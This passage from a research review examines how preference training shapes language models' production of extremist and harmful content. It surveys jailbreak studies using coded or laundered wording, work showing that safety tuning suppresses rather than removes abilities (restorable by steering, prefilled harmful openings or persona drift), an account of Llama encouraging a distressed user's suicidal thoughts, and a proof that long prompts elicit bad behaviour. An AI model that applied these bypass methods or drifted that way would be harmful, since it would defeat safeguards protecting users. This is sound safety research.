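| Vicuna | 75.0% | 77.2% | 71.2% |
| Mistral | 71.0% | 76.0% | 65.9% |
| Llama 2 | 57.7% | 94.5% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3 | 3.2% | – | – |

Out of 3,840 prompts, the undefended rates come to about 123 successes against Llama 3 and 3,737 against Gemma.

A success rate counts a vaguely sympathetic post and a plan for an attack as the same failure. Abishethvarman and colleagues therefore also graded each answer from 0 to 4:

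| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| 0 | Refusal |
| 1 | Ambiguous or suspicious text without a clear extremist ideology |
| 2 | Passive sympathy with extremist views |
| 3 | Propaganda that promotes or justifies violence |
| 4 | Recruitment, logistics or attack planning |

The researchers treat levels 0 to 2 as speech that democracies protect. Gemma's and DeepSeek's answers cluster at levels 2 and 3. The 97.3% success rate against Gemma must therefore include many level 2 answers, so part of that rate probably comes from text that the researchers would allow people to publish. The rate for Llama 3 was low because it refused.

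The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is hard to draw precisely. Praise for an extremist figure counts as level 2 and glorifying a past attack as level 3, but a post praising a man known only for his attack could be either. Laws don't provide a clearer boundary, since Germany bans Nazi slogans that the United States protects. Abishethvarman and colleagues acknowledge that the line is subjective.

The fine-tuning results suggest that safety training can backfire. The researchers replaced the answers at levels 3 and 4 with a standard disclaimer, kept the other answers as they were, and trained each model on the result. Llama 2's rate rose from 57.7% to 94.5%. The researchers do not explain the rise, but a plausible reason is that the training data still included answers that complied with the request without justifying violence, some of which sympathised with extremists. A model that had often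 refused could learn from these answers to comply. Fine-tuning also raised the rates for Mistral and Vicuna. The researchers seem to have measured the later rates on a held-out fifth of the prompts, about 768, so Vicuna's rise of 2.2 points could be chance, but Llama 2's rise of nearly 37 points is far too large for that.

This fine-tuning was supervised and used no comparisons between answers, so its results cannot show that RLHF fails. The held-out prompts came from the same template as the training prompts, so even the improvements for Gemma and DeepSeek may not carry over to requests that are worded differently.

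Llama 3 was both the evaluator and one of the models tested. This probably matters little for its own 3.2% rate, because refusals are easy to recognise. It matters more for the other five models, whose rates depend on what Llama 3 classifies as extremist, and the paper doesn't report how often its yes-or-no classifications matched human judgments. In a related task, sorting extremist answers into the four categories, accuracy ranged from 28% for DeepSeek's answers to 51% for Vicuna's, compared with about 25% for random guessing. Many answers ended with a warning about the risks of such text. The researchers' software removed these warnings before grading, so the grades apply only to the extremist passage, as it would appear if someone copied it out and posted it.

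### Ruiz and colleagues on political posts

Ruiz, Serbina and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Will They Go?*, measured how faithfully a model would argue for a given opinion. They wrote 90 opinion statements on 10 topics, including abortion, immigration, gun policy and taxation, with nine positions per topic running from the far left to the far right. They asked 31 open models to turn each statement into a short social media post designed to attract attention, and repeated this 10 times.

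Another model, Qwen3 30B, scored each post from 0 to 9 for how well it expressed the opinion. Dividing by 9 puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and each tested model's overall score is its average over all topics, positions and attempts. The mean for the 31 models was 0.853, and 23 of them scored above 0.85.

This figure does not measure extremist text directly, because Ruiz and colleagues designed only the two outermost positions on each side, 40 statements in all, to be extreme. The other 50 are mainstream policies. The mean does, however, set a minimum for the extreme statements. If *m* is the average score on the mainstream statements and *e* the average on the extreme ones, then

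(50*m* + 40*e*) / 90 = 0.853

Since *m* cannot exceed 1, *e* must be at least (90 × 0.853 − 50) / 40, or about 0.67. The models therefore scored an average of at least 6 out of 9 on statements that the researchers meant to be inflammatory. Some of those statements, such as making gun ownership compulsory or abolishing private health insurance at once, are radical but don't endorse violence, so even this minimum is weaker evidence about extremist content, as defined here, than it appears.

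### Pressure that backfires

Ruiz and colleagues then tried seven simple techniques for making the models more compliant. Only one helped strongly, raising every model's score, by 0.083 on average. Much of that gain came from one small model, Gemma 3 1B, whose score rose by 0.70. Without it, the mean gain is about 0.063. The technique is also a common way to improve a model's work on any writing task, so it may work partly by making the task clearer.

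Wording sometimes makes a model more careful. Four of the techniques lowered the mean score, by between 0.034 and 0.092, including framings that relied on deception or emotional pressure. One of them lowered the score of Qwen3.5 122B by 0.38. Perhaps its developers had trained it on similar attempts, or perhaps the pressure itself made the request look suspicious.

Success on one model also did not reliably predict success on another. The researchers combined techniques to suit one model and tried the combination on four others of similar size. They then repeated the process starting from a larger model. The combination beat the best single technique for the new model in three of the eight trials, by at most 0.021. Many of these models already scored above 0.95 with a single technique, which left little room for improvement.

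A low score can have several causes. Qwen3 gave a zero both to refusals and to posts that missed the subject entirely, because neither is useful to someone running an influence campaign. The difference is essential for judging safety training, since a model that cannot do a task has not learned to decline it. Gemma 3 1B had the lowest score, 0.25, but the technique that helped most raised it to 0.95, so the model was able to write the posts. Qwen3.5 27B and Sarvam 105B, from an Indian developer, both scored about 0.62. Qwen's posts leaned clearly to the left, which suggests that it refused mainly right-wing statements. Sarvam's were close to neutral, so its failures must have been spread more evenly between left and right, perhaps because it often misread the task.

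### The left–right gap

Of the 31 models, 29 scored higher on left-wing positions than on right-wing ones. Ruiz and colleagues single out immigration and LGBTQ+ rights, where the models expressed left-leaning opinions well but did worse, or refused, as the statements moved to the right. They conclude that models suppress content according to its political direction.

The statements do not support that conclusion very well, because the two ends of the scale differ in more than politics. On a plain reading, six of the ten far-right statements call for killing people, compared with two of the far-left ones. On immigration, the far-left statement calls for a world without borders and the far-right one for expelling everyone who is not white. A model with no political leaning that refused calls for violence or racial persecution would still score higher on the left. Ruiz and colleagues did not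 try to space the positions equally, and thought clearly opposed and inflammatory extremes were more important. Those extremes suit a test of how far a model will go, but a test of political bias would need left-wing and right-wing statements that are equally violent.

### How well the graders agree

Three people scored 210 of the posts so that Ruiz and colleagues could check the automatic judge. Agreement between the judge and the people's median score was 0.795 on Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The people's agreement with one another was only 0.478 on Krippendorff's α, a similar statistic. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. It looks odd that a model should agree with people better than they agree with each other, but the two numbers are not directly comparable. Both statistics have the form

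agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Ruiz and colleagues attribute the low α to the fact that most of the posts scored 8 or 9. Raters who assigned scores at random in those proportions would seldom differ by much, so the expected disagreement is small and a few real disagreements lower α a lot. Their version of κ almost ignores one-point differences, whereas their version of α can penalise them heavily when most scores sit at two neighbouring values. The raw figures support this explanation, since on average two of the human raters gave the same score 74% of the time and came within one point of each other 90% of the time.

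But the same concentration of high scores makes the check less useful. The sample had few refusals or half-hearted posts, so it is weak evidence of how well the judge tells the two apart. The human raters were also assessing whether a post expressed its intended opinion, which is easier to agree on than whether a text is extremist.

### Requests that do not sound alarming

Tests with openly extremist requests may miss models' weakness to disguised ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *When Harmless Words Harm* that coded language led five models to write material matching neo-Nazi ideology in 97% to 100% of cases. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that removing alarming wording from harmful requests raised the average failure rate of 10 models from 3.9% to 87.5% on one widely used dataset and from 10.6% to 79.1% on another.

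These two results most closely match the definition of a semantic vulnerability, because the wording of the request changes while its aim stays much the same. They also suggest that many models had learned to react to certain words rather than to recognise the harm behind them. Golchin and Wetter's datasets cover harmful requests in general, not extremism specifically, and their result depends on the rewritten requests asking for the same thing as the originals. Both researchers work for Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing models and so stands to gain from the finding that existing test data is poor. But the models they tested included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which shows that the problem is not confined to small open models like those in XGUARD.

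Zhang and colleagues had three models score each text out of 10 for how closely it matched the ideology, and counted an average of 6 or more as a success. This grading has a weakness, because two of the graders, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, were also being tested, and the paper reports no comparison with human judgements. If the grades are right, these models could detect neo-Nazi content in a finished text after failing to detect it in the request. Checking the output might therefore catch extremist texts that the model did not refuse to write.

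### Differences between models

Zhang and colleagues also asked models for neo-Nazi commentary on real events without disguising the request. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1 refused every time, Qwen3 8B refused 73% of the time, and Mistral 7B never refused. But Mistral's answers averaged 4.3 out of 10, below the threshold for success, so a model that never refuses may still not produce what the user wants.

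These refusals and Llama 3's 3.2% in XGUARD show that training can make a model reliably refuse plainly extremist requests. They do not show that reinforcement learning is necessary, since Meta tuned Llama 3.1, the next version, with DPO.

A ranking of models from one of these tests is a poor guide to how they will rank in another. DeepSeek R1 rejected every plain request when Zhang and colleagues used it through the company's service, but the small 7B version produced extremist content for 82.8% of XGUARD's prompts. The two differ in size, and the service may have filters that a downloaded model lacks, which also complicates audits of consumer chatbots. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger relative of the model that refused almost everything in XGUARD, scored 0.88 in Ruiz and colleagues' test, where more than half the statements were mainstream.

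The gaps between models nearly disappeared when requests used coded language. GPT-4o, which had rejected every plain request, failed as completely as Qwen3 8B and slightly more often than Mistral 7B. A model's record on plain requests may therefore be a very poor predictor of how it handles the same content in less recognisable words.

Ruiz and colleagues attribute the differences they found mainly to developers' choices after pretraining. Their evidence fits this explanation, since models of similar size behaved very differently and Qwen3.5's scores fell from 0.93 at 2 billion parameters to 0.62 at 27 billion. The task should be easier for a larger model, so the drop probably reflects more refusals. But the 31 models also differ in pretraining data, and the researchers did not compare any of them with a version without preference training.

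## What preference training changes inside a model

Preference training may remove a model's ability to write propaganda, or it may only teach the model not to use that ability. The model's refusals look the same either way. The difference matters because a change of wording could bring back a suppressed ability, whereas the model would have to relearn a removed one. To tell the two apart, researchers compare the numbers inside a model before and after preference training, and alter those numbers to see what the model then writes.

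### Extremist text in the training data

Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, estimated how much extremist text a base model would be exposed to in Dolma, a public collection of about 3 trillion tokens of English text used to train the OLMo series of open models. Most of Dolma comes from web collections that other developers also use, so most general-purpose models have probably been trained on many of the same documents.

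The researchers drew 200,000 documents at random and had language models check each one against three definitions of extremism, one from the British government and two from scholars in the field. Gemma 4, the most cautious of the four models, flagged 390 documents as meeting at least one definition, and GPT-4o mini confirmed 217 of them. Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, then read 30 of the confirmed documents, 10 for each definition. Ten were extremist (nine right-wing and one left-wing), and two of these called for violence. Another six were hate speech without an extremist narrative. Since about half of the 30 were extremist or hate speech, the researchers estimated that the sample contained around 100 such documents, or 1 in 2,000. At that rate, the roughly 5 billion documents in Dolma that are not computer code would include about 2.5 million, or hundreds of thousands if the estimate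 is ten times too high.

The estimate depends heavily on one person's reading of 30 texts. With so few, the true share could be from about 35% to 70%, even if every judgement was right. Leaving out the hate speech would lower the rate to about 1 in 3,000. But the researchers had no good way to recheck the documents that the first stage rejected, so they treat their figure as a lower bound. Blocking known extremist websites would not remove all of this material, because some of it came from comments on general message boards.

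### A probe for party politics

The most direct comparison of a model before and after tuning concerns party politics, not extremism. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam compares the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The model has 32 layers, and for every token, each layer passes a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations, to the next layer.

A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict something about a text from these activations alone. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, an earlier paper, trained probes on the tuned model with 190,491 tweets by sitting members of the US Congress, using the author's party as the label. A probe learns one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers, and the weights together define a direction. The score of a text is

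s = h · ω

where h is the list of activations, ω is the list of weights, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. Positive scores point to a Republican author and negative ones to a Democrat. Given one random tweet from each party, the probe at layer 18 scores the Republican one higher about 93.5% of the time. When Tam simply asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. The two figures measure different things, but the model does seem to register more about partisanship than it reports.

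For *The Neutral Mask*, Tam gave the base and tuned versions of the model 84 unfinished sentences on subjects from abortion and the Vietnam War to cooking a steak. The base model's scores ranged from −0.500 to 1.253, a spread of 1.753, and the tuned model's from −0.011 to 0.388, a spread of about 0.40. The narrowing remains without the base model's highest score, which came from a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Excluding that sentence would lower the standard deviation of the base model's scores from 0.235 to about 0.20, still nearly three times the tuned model's 0.07.

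The generated text also changed. The base model completed the Heritage Foundation sentence in the foundation's own voice, while the tuned model gave a numbered list of the foundation's positions. On the abortion question, the base model called access a right, and the tuned model set out arguments on both sides.

A score on this scale depends on more than how partisan an answer is. The tuned model averaged 0.169, on the Republican side, even though its text was balanced. Tam traces most of this offset to the average score of the congressional tweets used in the analysis, and part of the rest to a formal, numbered style of writing that was more common in the Republican tweets. The offset does not conflict with the left-leaning results that questionnaires often produce, because questionnaires force a model to agree or disagree.

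### Features that fall silent

Tam then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into parts that people can interpret more easily. It learns a dictionary of patterns, called features, and rebuilds each list of activations from only a few of them. Tam's dictionary has 32,768 features, and any one input can use 64 of them. By reading the 30 tweets that activated a feature most strongly, Tam identified five features that represent political content, such as attacks on the Biden administration or support for progressive legislation.

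In the tuned model, all five features were at zero on all 84 prompts, but they were rarely active in the base model either. There, the anti-Biden feature was active on the Heritage Foundation sentence, and another was active on six prompts, including ones about healthy breakfasts and buying a car. The change across all features was larger. The base model used 706 different features across the prompts and the tuned model used only 244. On an average prompt, the two models shared 18 of their 64 active features.

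The features' inactivity on these prompts also doesn't mean that tuning removed them. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam found the same five by running partisan tweets through the tuned model, so they still activate on partisan text.

### Two steering tests that seem to disagree

Probes and features show what information a model holds, but the model may not use it. Steering tests this by adding a direction to the activations while the model writes:

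h′ = h + α · d

Here d is the direction and α is the strength of the push. If the text changes in the expected way, the direction influences what the model writes.

Tam steered both versions of Llama along five single features, two for political content and three for writing style, using 12 prompts. When pushed strongly along the anti-Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the tuned model still described their aims neutrally. Tam concludes that tuning cut the causal link between the partisan structure and the text. Tam supports this with example outputs but does not measure how far the text moved. At least one example is unconvincing, because the base model called abortion access a right both with and without a push along the progressive feature.

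In the earlier paper, though, steering did change the tuned model's answers. On 150 prompts, Tam pushed the model's activations along the full partisan direction by 15% to 30% of their size. The model described Medicare for All as more equitable when pushed left and as a nightmare for taxpayers when pushed right. It also attributed made-up statements to real politicians and doctors. The direction did not always work as labelled. When pushed right on the repeal of Obamacare, the model cited medical associations that opposed repeal.

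The size of the push may explain part of the difference. At the highest strength in *The Neutral Mask*, a single feature moved the partisan score by at most 1.46, while the full direction moved it by 12.00, about eight times as far. A single feature is mostly unaligned with the partisan direction, so pushing along it is inefficient. But a shift of 1.46 is nearly nine times the gap between the average Democratic and Republican tweets, and it was enough to change the base model's text. Tuning therefore seems at least to have increased the push needed to change the text. Tam also tested the full direction, but reports only the change in score, not the text the tuned model wrote. The score doesn't indicate whether that text changed, because the arithmetic of the push shifts the score by the same amount in the base and tuned models.

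Another possible explanation is the format of the prompts. In *The Neutral Mask*, the later paper, the tuned model starts a new sentence, as an assistant would when answering a user. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, it continues the prompt as web text might, once even adding a columnist's byline with a date and time. This suggests that the model received the prompts as a conversation in the later test and as plain text in the earlier one. If so, much of its neutrality may depend on whether it is writing in the assistant's turn. The conversation format could also explain some of the narrowing in scores, since it adds the same tokens to every prompt. This is an inference from the printed outputs, and repeating both tests in both formats would check it.

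Despite this uncertainty, the two papers together are good evidence that tuning suppressed partisan writing in this model without removing its capacity for it. They cover one fairly small model, whose training included DPO but no reinforcement learning. Tam also trained the probe only on the tuned version, so the base model's scores can't be definitively matched to either party. Training a second probe on the base model would show more directly whether the partisan structure existed before tuning.

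These findings apply to extremism only by inference. The tweets came from elected members of two mainstream parties, and the probe learned what separates those parties. Endorsement of violence may correspond to a different direction, and training may affect it differently, since developers usually want a model to discuss abortion even-handedly but refuse to promote a massacre. Tam suggests the pattern may hold for other values, and studies of toxic language and refusal, which are closer to extremism, offer some support.

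### Toxic language after DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced the effect of DPO on toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Part of each layer in this model works like a store of word associations. It contains 4,096 vectors, each with its own trigger, and its output is

Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the incoming activations, kᵢ is a trigger, vᵢ is the vector paired with it, and f turns the match between x and kᵢ into a strength. When the match is good, the layer adds more of vᵢ, which makes certain words more likely. Lee and colleagues found vectors that promote insults and obscenities.

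They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations, one toxic and one not. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet almost none of the weights had changed noticeably, and the toxic vectors were still there. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had together moved x away from the triggers. When the researchers strengthened the triggers of just seven toxic vectors, the score rose to 0.458, slightly above where it had started.

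This is a clear case of suppression, because the researchers could restore the behaviour without teaching the model anything. Lee and colleagues suspect the KL penalty is the cause, since it favours small changes over removing what the model has learned. They did not test this by training without the penalty. Their toxic examples also came from software that steered GPT-2 towards toxic text, not from human raters. In addition, a tendency to swear is much simpler than an ability to argue for an extremist cause.

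### Refusals a few tokens deep

Modern assistants usually refuse extremist requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) examined how far into an answer the effect of safety training reaches. Using 330 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers, the researchers measured the KL divergence between a tuned model's predictions and its base model's at each token. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was large in the first few tokens and small after that.

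The opening words of an answer also had a large effect on base models. Llama 2's base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its answer with a stock refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma's base version, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Base models have evidently learned from ordinary text that people who start by refusing a request seldom go on to fulfill it. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by doing little more than making such openings likely.

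The weakness appears when an answer doesn't open with a refusal. Once the first few tokens of a harmful answer were in place, the tuned models' failure rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. Meta trained the chat version of Llama 2 with reinforcement learning on human preferences, so this result, unlike Tam's, applies to RLHF in the strict sense. It may help explain why coded requests for neo-Nazi material succeeded so often against models that refused plain ones. If the wording does not prompt a refusal at the start, little may stop the rest of the answer. However, Qi and colleagues did not test coded language, and their instructions covered harm in general.

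Later work confirms the pattern but shows that shallow refusals result partly from how developers apply preference training. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also report that later parts of an answer keep the base model's preferences, which they attribute to a training signal that weakens along the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO, with average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens of 9.0 compared with 3.3.

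A model's activations may also indicate that content is harmful even when its text does not. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes interrupting an answer with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and reading the activations there. The signal of harmful content was strong at this marker and grew clearer as the answer went on, but it was much weaker at the answer's ordinary words. This also fits the idea that trained caution depends partly on the conversation format.

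### How the training method shapes refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues described refusal as a single direction in a model's activations. They found it by averaging the activations for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts, then subtracting one average from the other. If refusal always depended on one direction, a small disturbance in the right place might switch it off.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) cite evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a model could recognise harm and still comply. To test whether the training method changes how refusal works, they trained three base models in three ways: on sample answers, on sample answers preceded by reasoning about safety, and with ORPO, a relative of DPO that learns from pairs of answers.

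The table gives the attack success rate on 2,000 disguised harmful prompts and, after the slash, the share of 250 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that the model refused.

| Model | Base | Sample answers | Answers with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5% / 6.0% | 47.8% / 59.6% | 45.3% / 42.8% | 21.8% / 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.1% / 0.4% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 3.4% / 31.6% |
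| Qwen3 8B | 51.2% / 17.2% | 35.3% / 62.4% | 36.6% / 24.0% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

ORPO, which learns from preferences, gave the best protection on all three models and caused fewer needless refusals than training on sample answers. This counts against any general claim that learning from preferences makes models easier to manipulate. However, some of ORPO's advantage may come from its training data. It used 11,179 prompts, apparently all from the safety set, while the other two methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts.

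Each method gave the model a refusal direction different from the base model's. Sample answers and ORPO produced fairly similar directions, while training with reasoning produced a more distinct one. In Llama 3.1 8B, after training on sample answers, a single attention head (a component that carries information between tokens) had the largest effect on refusal, and it worked against refusing. After ORPO, the influence was spread more widely. Safety training therefore does not always produce the same refusal mechanism, and a weakness found in one model may not exist in another that was trained differently.

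Nguyen and colleagues left out methods in which a model learns from answers it writes during training, because these would have made the data impossible to match. Their results therefore don't cover RLHF in the strict sense. The prompts also covered harmful requests in general, so a small overall drop in attack success could include a larger or smaller drop on extremist content.

### Drift away from the assistant

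Some of the evidence above suggests that a model's caution depends on whether it is acting as the assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this role inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. They then averaged the activations for each character and looked for the main ways these averages differed.

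In all three models, the characters differed most along a range from fantastical or dramatic figures to evaluators and consultants, with the default assistant close to the evaluators and consultants. The researchers defined the "assistant axis" as the difference between the default assistant's activations and the average of the other characters'. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more willing to take on another identity completely, and strong pushes often led to a mystical, theatrical style.

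The axis probably exists before tuning. When the researchers ran the tuned Gemma model's answers through its base version, they found nearly the same main differences between characters. Preference training and the other later training stages therefore seem to select a character from a range the model already has. The model can still produce the other characters, and Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant.

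Conversation alone can move a model away from the assistant end of the axis. Emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature had this effect, while coding and other practical tasks kept models near the assistant end. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted steadily and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within a normal range along the axis reduced this behaviour, which is evidence that the drift helped to cause it.

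This is a plausible route for a semantic vulnerability because it requires no attack or technical skill. It is less clear whether it leads to extremism. For Gemma and Llama, "zealot" was among the five characters least like the default assistant, but the conversations that caused drift were about distress and self-reflection, not politics. A model could also accept a bad argument for an extreme view while still acting as a polite assistant. Researchers could test this by running political debates like those of Geng and colleagues on the open models from that study and measuring each model's position on the axis. This would show whether a model that changes its stated view also moves away from the assistant.

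## Mathematical arguments about what preference training can guarantee

An experiment covers only the models and prompts tested, while a proof could in principle cover every possible wording of a prompt. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, calls RLHF effective in practice but "theoretically fragile", and treats it as an open question whether anyone can guarantee that a model will never behave in a given harmful way. The existing proofs all rest on simplifying assumptions about models, so their relevance to extremist content depends on how well those assumptions match real models.

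### The best possible model under the KL penalty

RLHF maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, and the ideal solution has an exact formula. Take a single prompt and let π(y) be the probability of answer y. The quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where Σ adds up over all possible answers. Now define another distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

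Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the first expression cancels π_ref and leaves

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best π is π*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) takes this formula from earlier work and builds DPO on it.

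Ideal tuning therefore multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so they sum to 1. Suppose a model gives an extremist answer to a prompt with probability 0.20 and a harmless one with probability 0.80. The reward model scores the extremist answer 6 points lower, and β is 1. The odds of the extremist answer start at 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, and tuning multiplies them by exp(−6), or about 0.0025, to give about 0.00062. The probability of the extremist answer falls from 20% to about 0.06%. It would fall only to about 1.2% if β were 2, and to about 1 in 650,000 if β were 0.5.

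The probability of the extremist answer never reaches zero, because the multiplier is always positive. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) argues that RLHF-style reweighting tends to preserve the range of behaviours the starting model can produce. Even a small probability can matter in practice. At 0.06%, someone who samples 1,000 answers to the same prompt has about a 46% chance of getting the extremist one at least once.

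Like training on human feedback, supervised training can't bring an answer's probability to exactly zero, because language models calculate probabilities with a function that gives every token a positive value. Dropping the KL penalty would not help much. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that maximising reward alone makes the model collapse onto a very narrow set of outputs. They interpret the penalised version as a Bayesian update, in which the starting model is the prior belief and the reward is the evidence.

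The formula describes the target of training, and a real network may fall well short of it. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little practical difference compared with stopping training early. The paper cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which, at a given KL divergence, the penalty increased the reward model's score but not the true reward.

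The formula also applies to one prompt at a time, so it gives no reason to expect that the 6-point gap will remain when someone rewords the request. If the reward model scored both answers equally in the new context, the extremist answer would stay at 20%.

### Behavior Expectation Bounds

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to prove something about all wordings at once. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour. It then treats the model as a mixture of two parts:

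P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P₋ is a part that behaves badly and P₊ a part that behaves well. Three numbers describe the mixture:

- α is the weight of the badly behaved part before anyone has typed a prompt.
- β is a minimum for how far apart the two parts are, measured as the average KL divergence per sentence on text written by P₋. It has nothing to do with the training coefficient β.
- γ is a negative number that limits how well P₋ can behave. Its average score must be γ or lower after every possible prompt.

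If a model has such a mixture with α above zero, Wolf and colleagues' Theorem 1 guarantees that some prompt will bring the average score of its next sentence below γ + ε, for any positive ε, however small. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which part is writing. By the ordinary rules of probability,

odds of P₋ after the prompt = α/(1 − α) · P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

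Text generated by P₋ is more likely under P₋ than under P₊, and each sentence adds at least β, on average, to the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. So at least one prompt of *n* sentences must multiply the odds of P₋ over P₊ by e^(βn) or more. As these odds grow, the whole model comes to behave like P₋, however small α was at first.

Suppose α is 0.0001 and each sentence provides 2 nats of evidence. A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, so each sentence is e² (about 7.4) times as likely under P₋.

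| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the badly behaved part |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 23% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 6 | 94% |
| 7 | 99% |

The weight stays low for three sentences, then rises steeply and passes 50% at the fifth. A tester who stopped after two sentences would think the model was safe. If the bad part were a thousand times rarer, the prompt would need only three or four more sentences, because the required length depends on the logarithm of α.

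Other defences also lengthen the prompt needed, but do no more than that. If the developer starts the conversation with instructions to behave well, the required length grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the system writes *n* answers and returns the best behaved, the prompt must be longer by (log *n*)/β. In a conversation, the model's own refusals become evidence for the well-behaved part, so the user needs more text in total than in a single prompt. A prompt can also favour P₊, which could explain why some kinds of pressure made models less compliant in Ruiz and colleagues' tests.

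Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on the chat version of Llama 2 13B. Nobody knows how to extract the two parts of a real model, so they used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for P₋. The chat model lost its trained behaviour once its context held roughly three sentences from this copy, close to the length they had estimated from the theory. An opening instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. They tested agreeableness and anti-immigration statements, the latter being closer to extremism but still far from endorsing violence.

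Their estimate of β, about 20, is rough. It comes from comparing the badly behaved copy with the ordinary chat model, which stood in for P₊. In the other experiment, the chat model stood in for the whole mixture. According to the theory, P₊ and the mixture should diverge as the prompt gets longer, because the mixture comes to resemble P₋ and P₊ does not.

### Whether real models fit the theorem

The theorem applies to any frozen model that has the required mixture, however it was trained, so it is not specific to RLHF. Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to tell apart from good behaviour, so that fewer sentences are enough to bring it out. They base this on their estimates of β, which were five times larger for the RLHF-trained model than for the base model on both behaviours. With invented numbers, a base model with α at 0.01 and 0.4 nats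 per sentence would need 12 sentences to pass even odds, whereas the tuned model in the table needs five.

Wolf and colleagues leave this open, and they also found that it takes little effort to elicit unwanted behaviour from base models. The larger β may simply reflect that tuned models concentrate probability on fewer continuations, which would raise their KL divergence from almost any other model. A proper test of the conjecture would compare how much text the base and tuned models each need before they produce the same behaviour.

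The mixture is not hard to justify. A base model learns from many sources of text, and any division of those sources into two groups gives a mathematically valid mixture of two parts. The Bayesian update then follows from the definition of conditional probability. The requirement that P₋ behave badly after *every* prompt is harder to meet. Extremist forums contain small talk and football results as well as propaganda, so a part made up of forum text would often fail it.

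A positive probability of bad behaviour also does not imply that the model contains the part the theorem requires, one that stays bad in every context. Suppose a model writes an extremist sentence with probability 0.0001 at each step, whatever came before. No prompt can raise that probability. The theorem does not apply to this model, because long runs of extremist sentences become so rare that they leave no fixed share of probability for a part that keeps behaving badly. Real language models are much more sensitive to context, which is why the theory has some appeal. But whether a particular model contains such a part is close to the question the theorem was supposed to answer.

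The two parts also have to be easy to tell apart. A recruiter and a historian who quotes recruiters may write similar sentences for some time. If each sentence gave only 0.1 nats of evidence, reaching even odds would take about 92 sentences instead of five. Wolf and colleagues show that a weaker version of the result still holds if the difference between the parts shrinks slowly as the prompt grows, but the prompt must be longer. A chat model may also learn to treat the user's words differently from its own. A pasted manifesto could then be evidence about the user but provide little evidence about what the assistant will write next.

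The proof establishes that a prompt exists, but its construction draws text from P₋, which an outsider cannot do with a closed model. Wolf and colleagues showed experimentally that a stand-in for P₋ can work when the model's weights are public. They also proved that, under a further assumption about how much the evidence varies, most sufficiently long texts drawn from P₋ would succeed. Finding a prompt could therefore be easy with a good stand-in and very hard without one.

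The theorem also covers only the model, not the product around it. A separate classifier that reads finished answers can withhold all of them, whereas choosing the best of *n* answers always returns one. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that such a classifier would catch some of the neo-Nazi text that models fail to refuse. The classifier may have weaknesses, but Theorem 1 does not show how to exploit them.

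### Why the training signal fades along an answer

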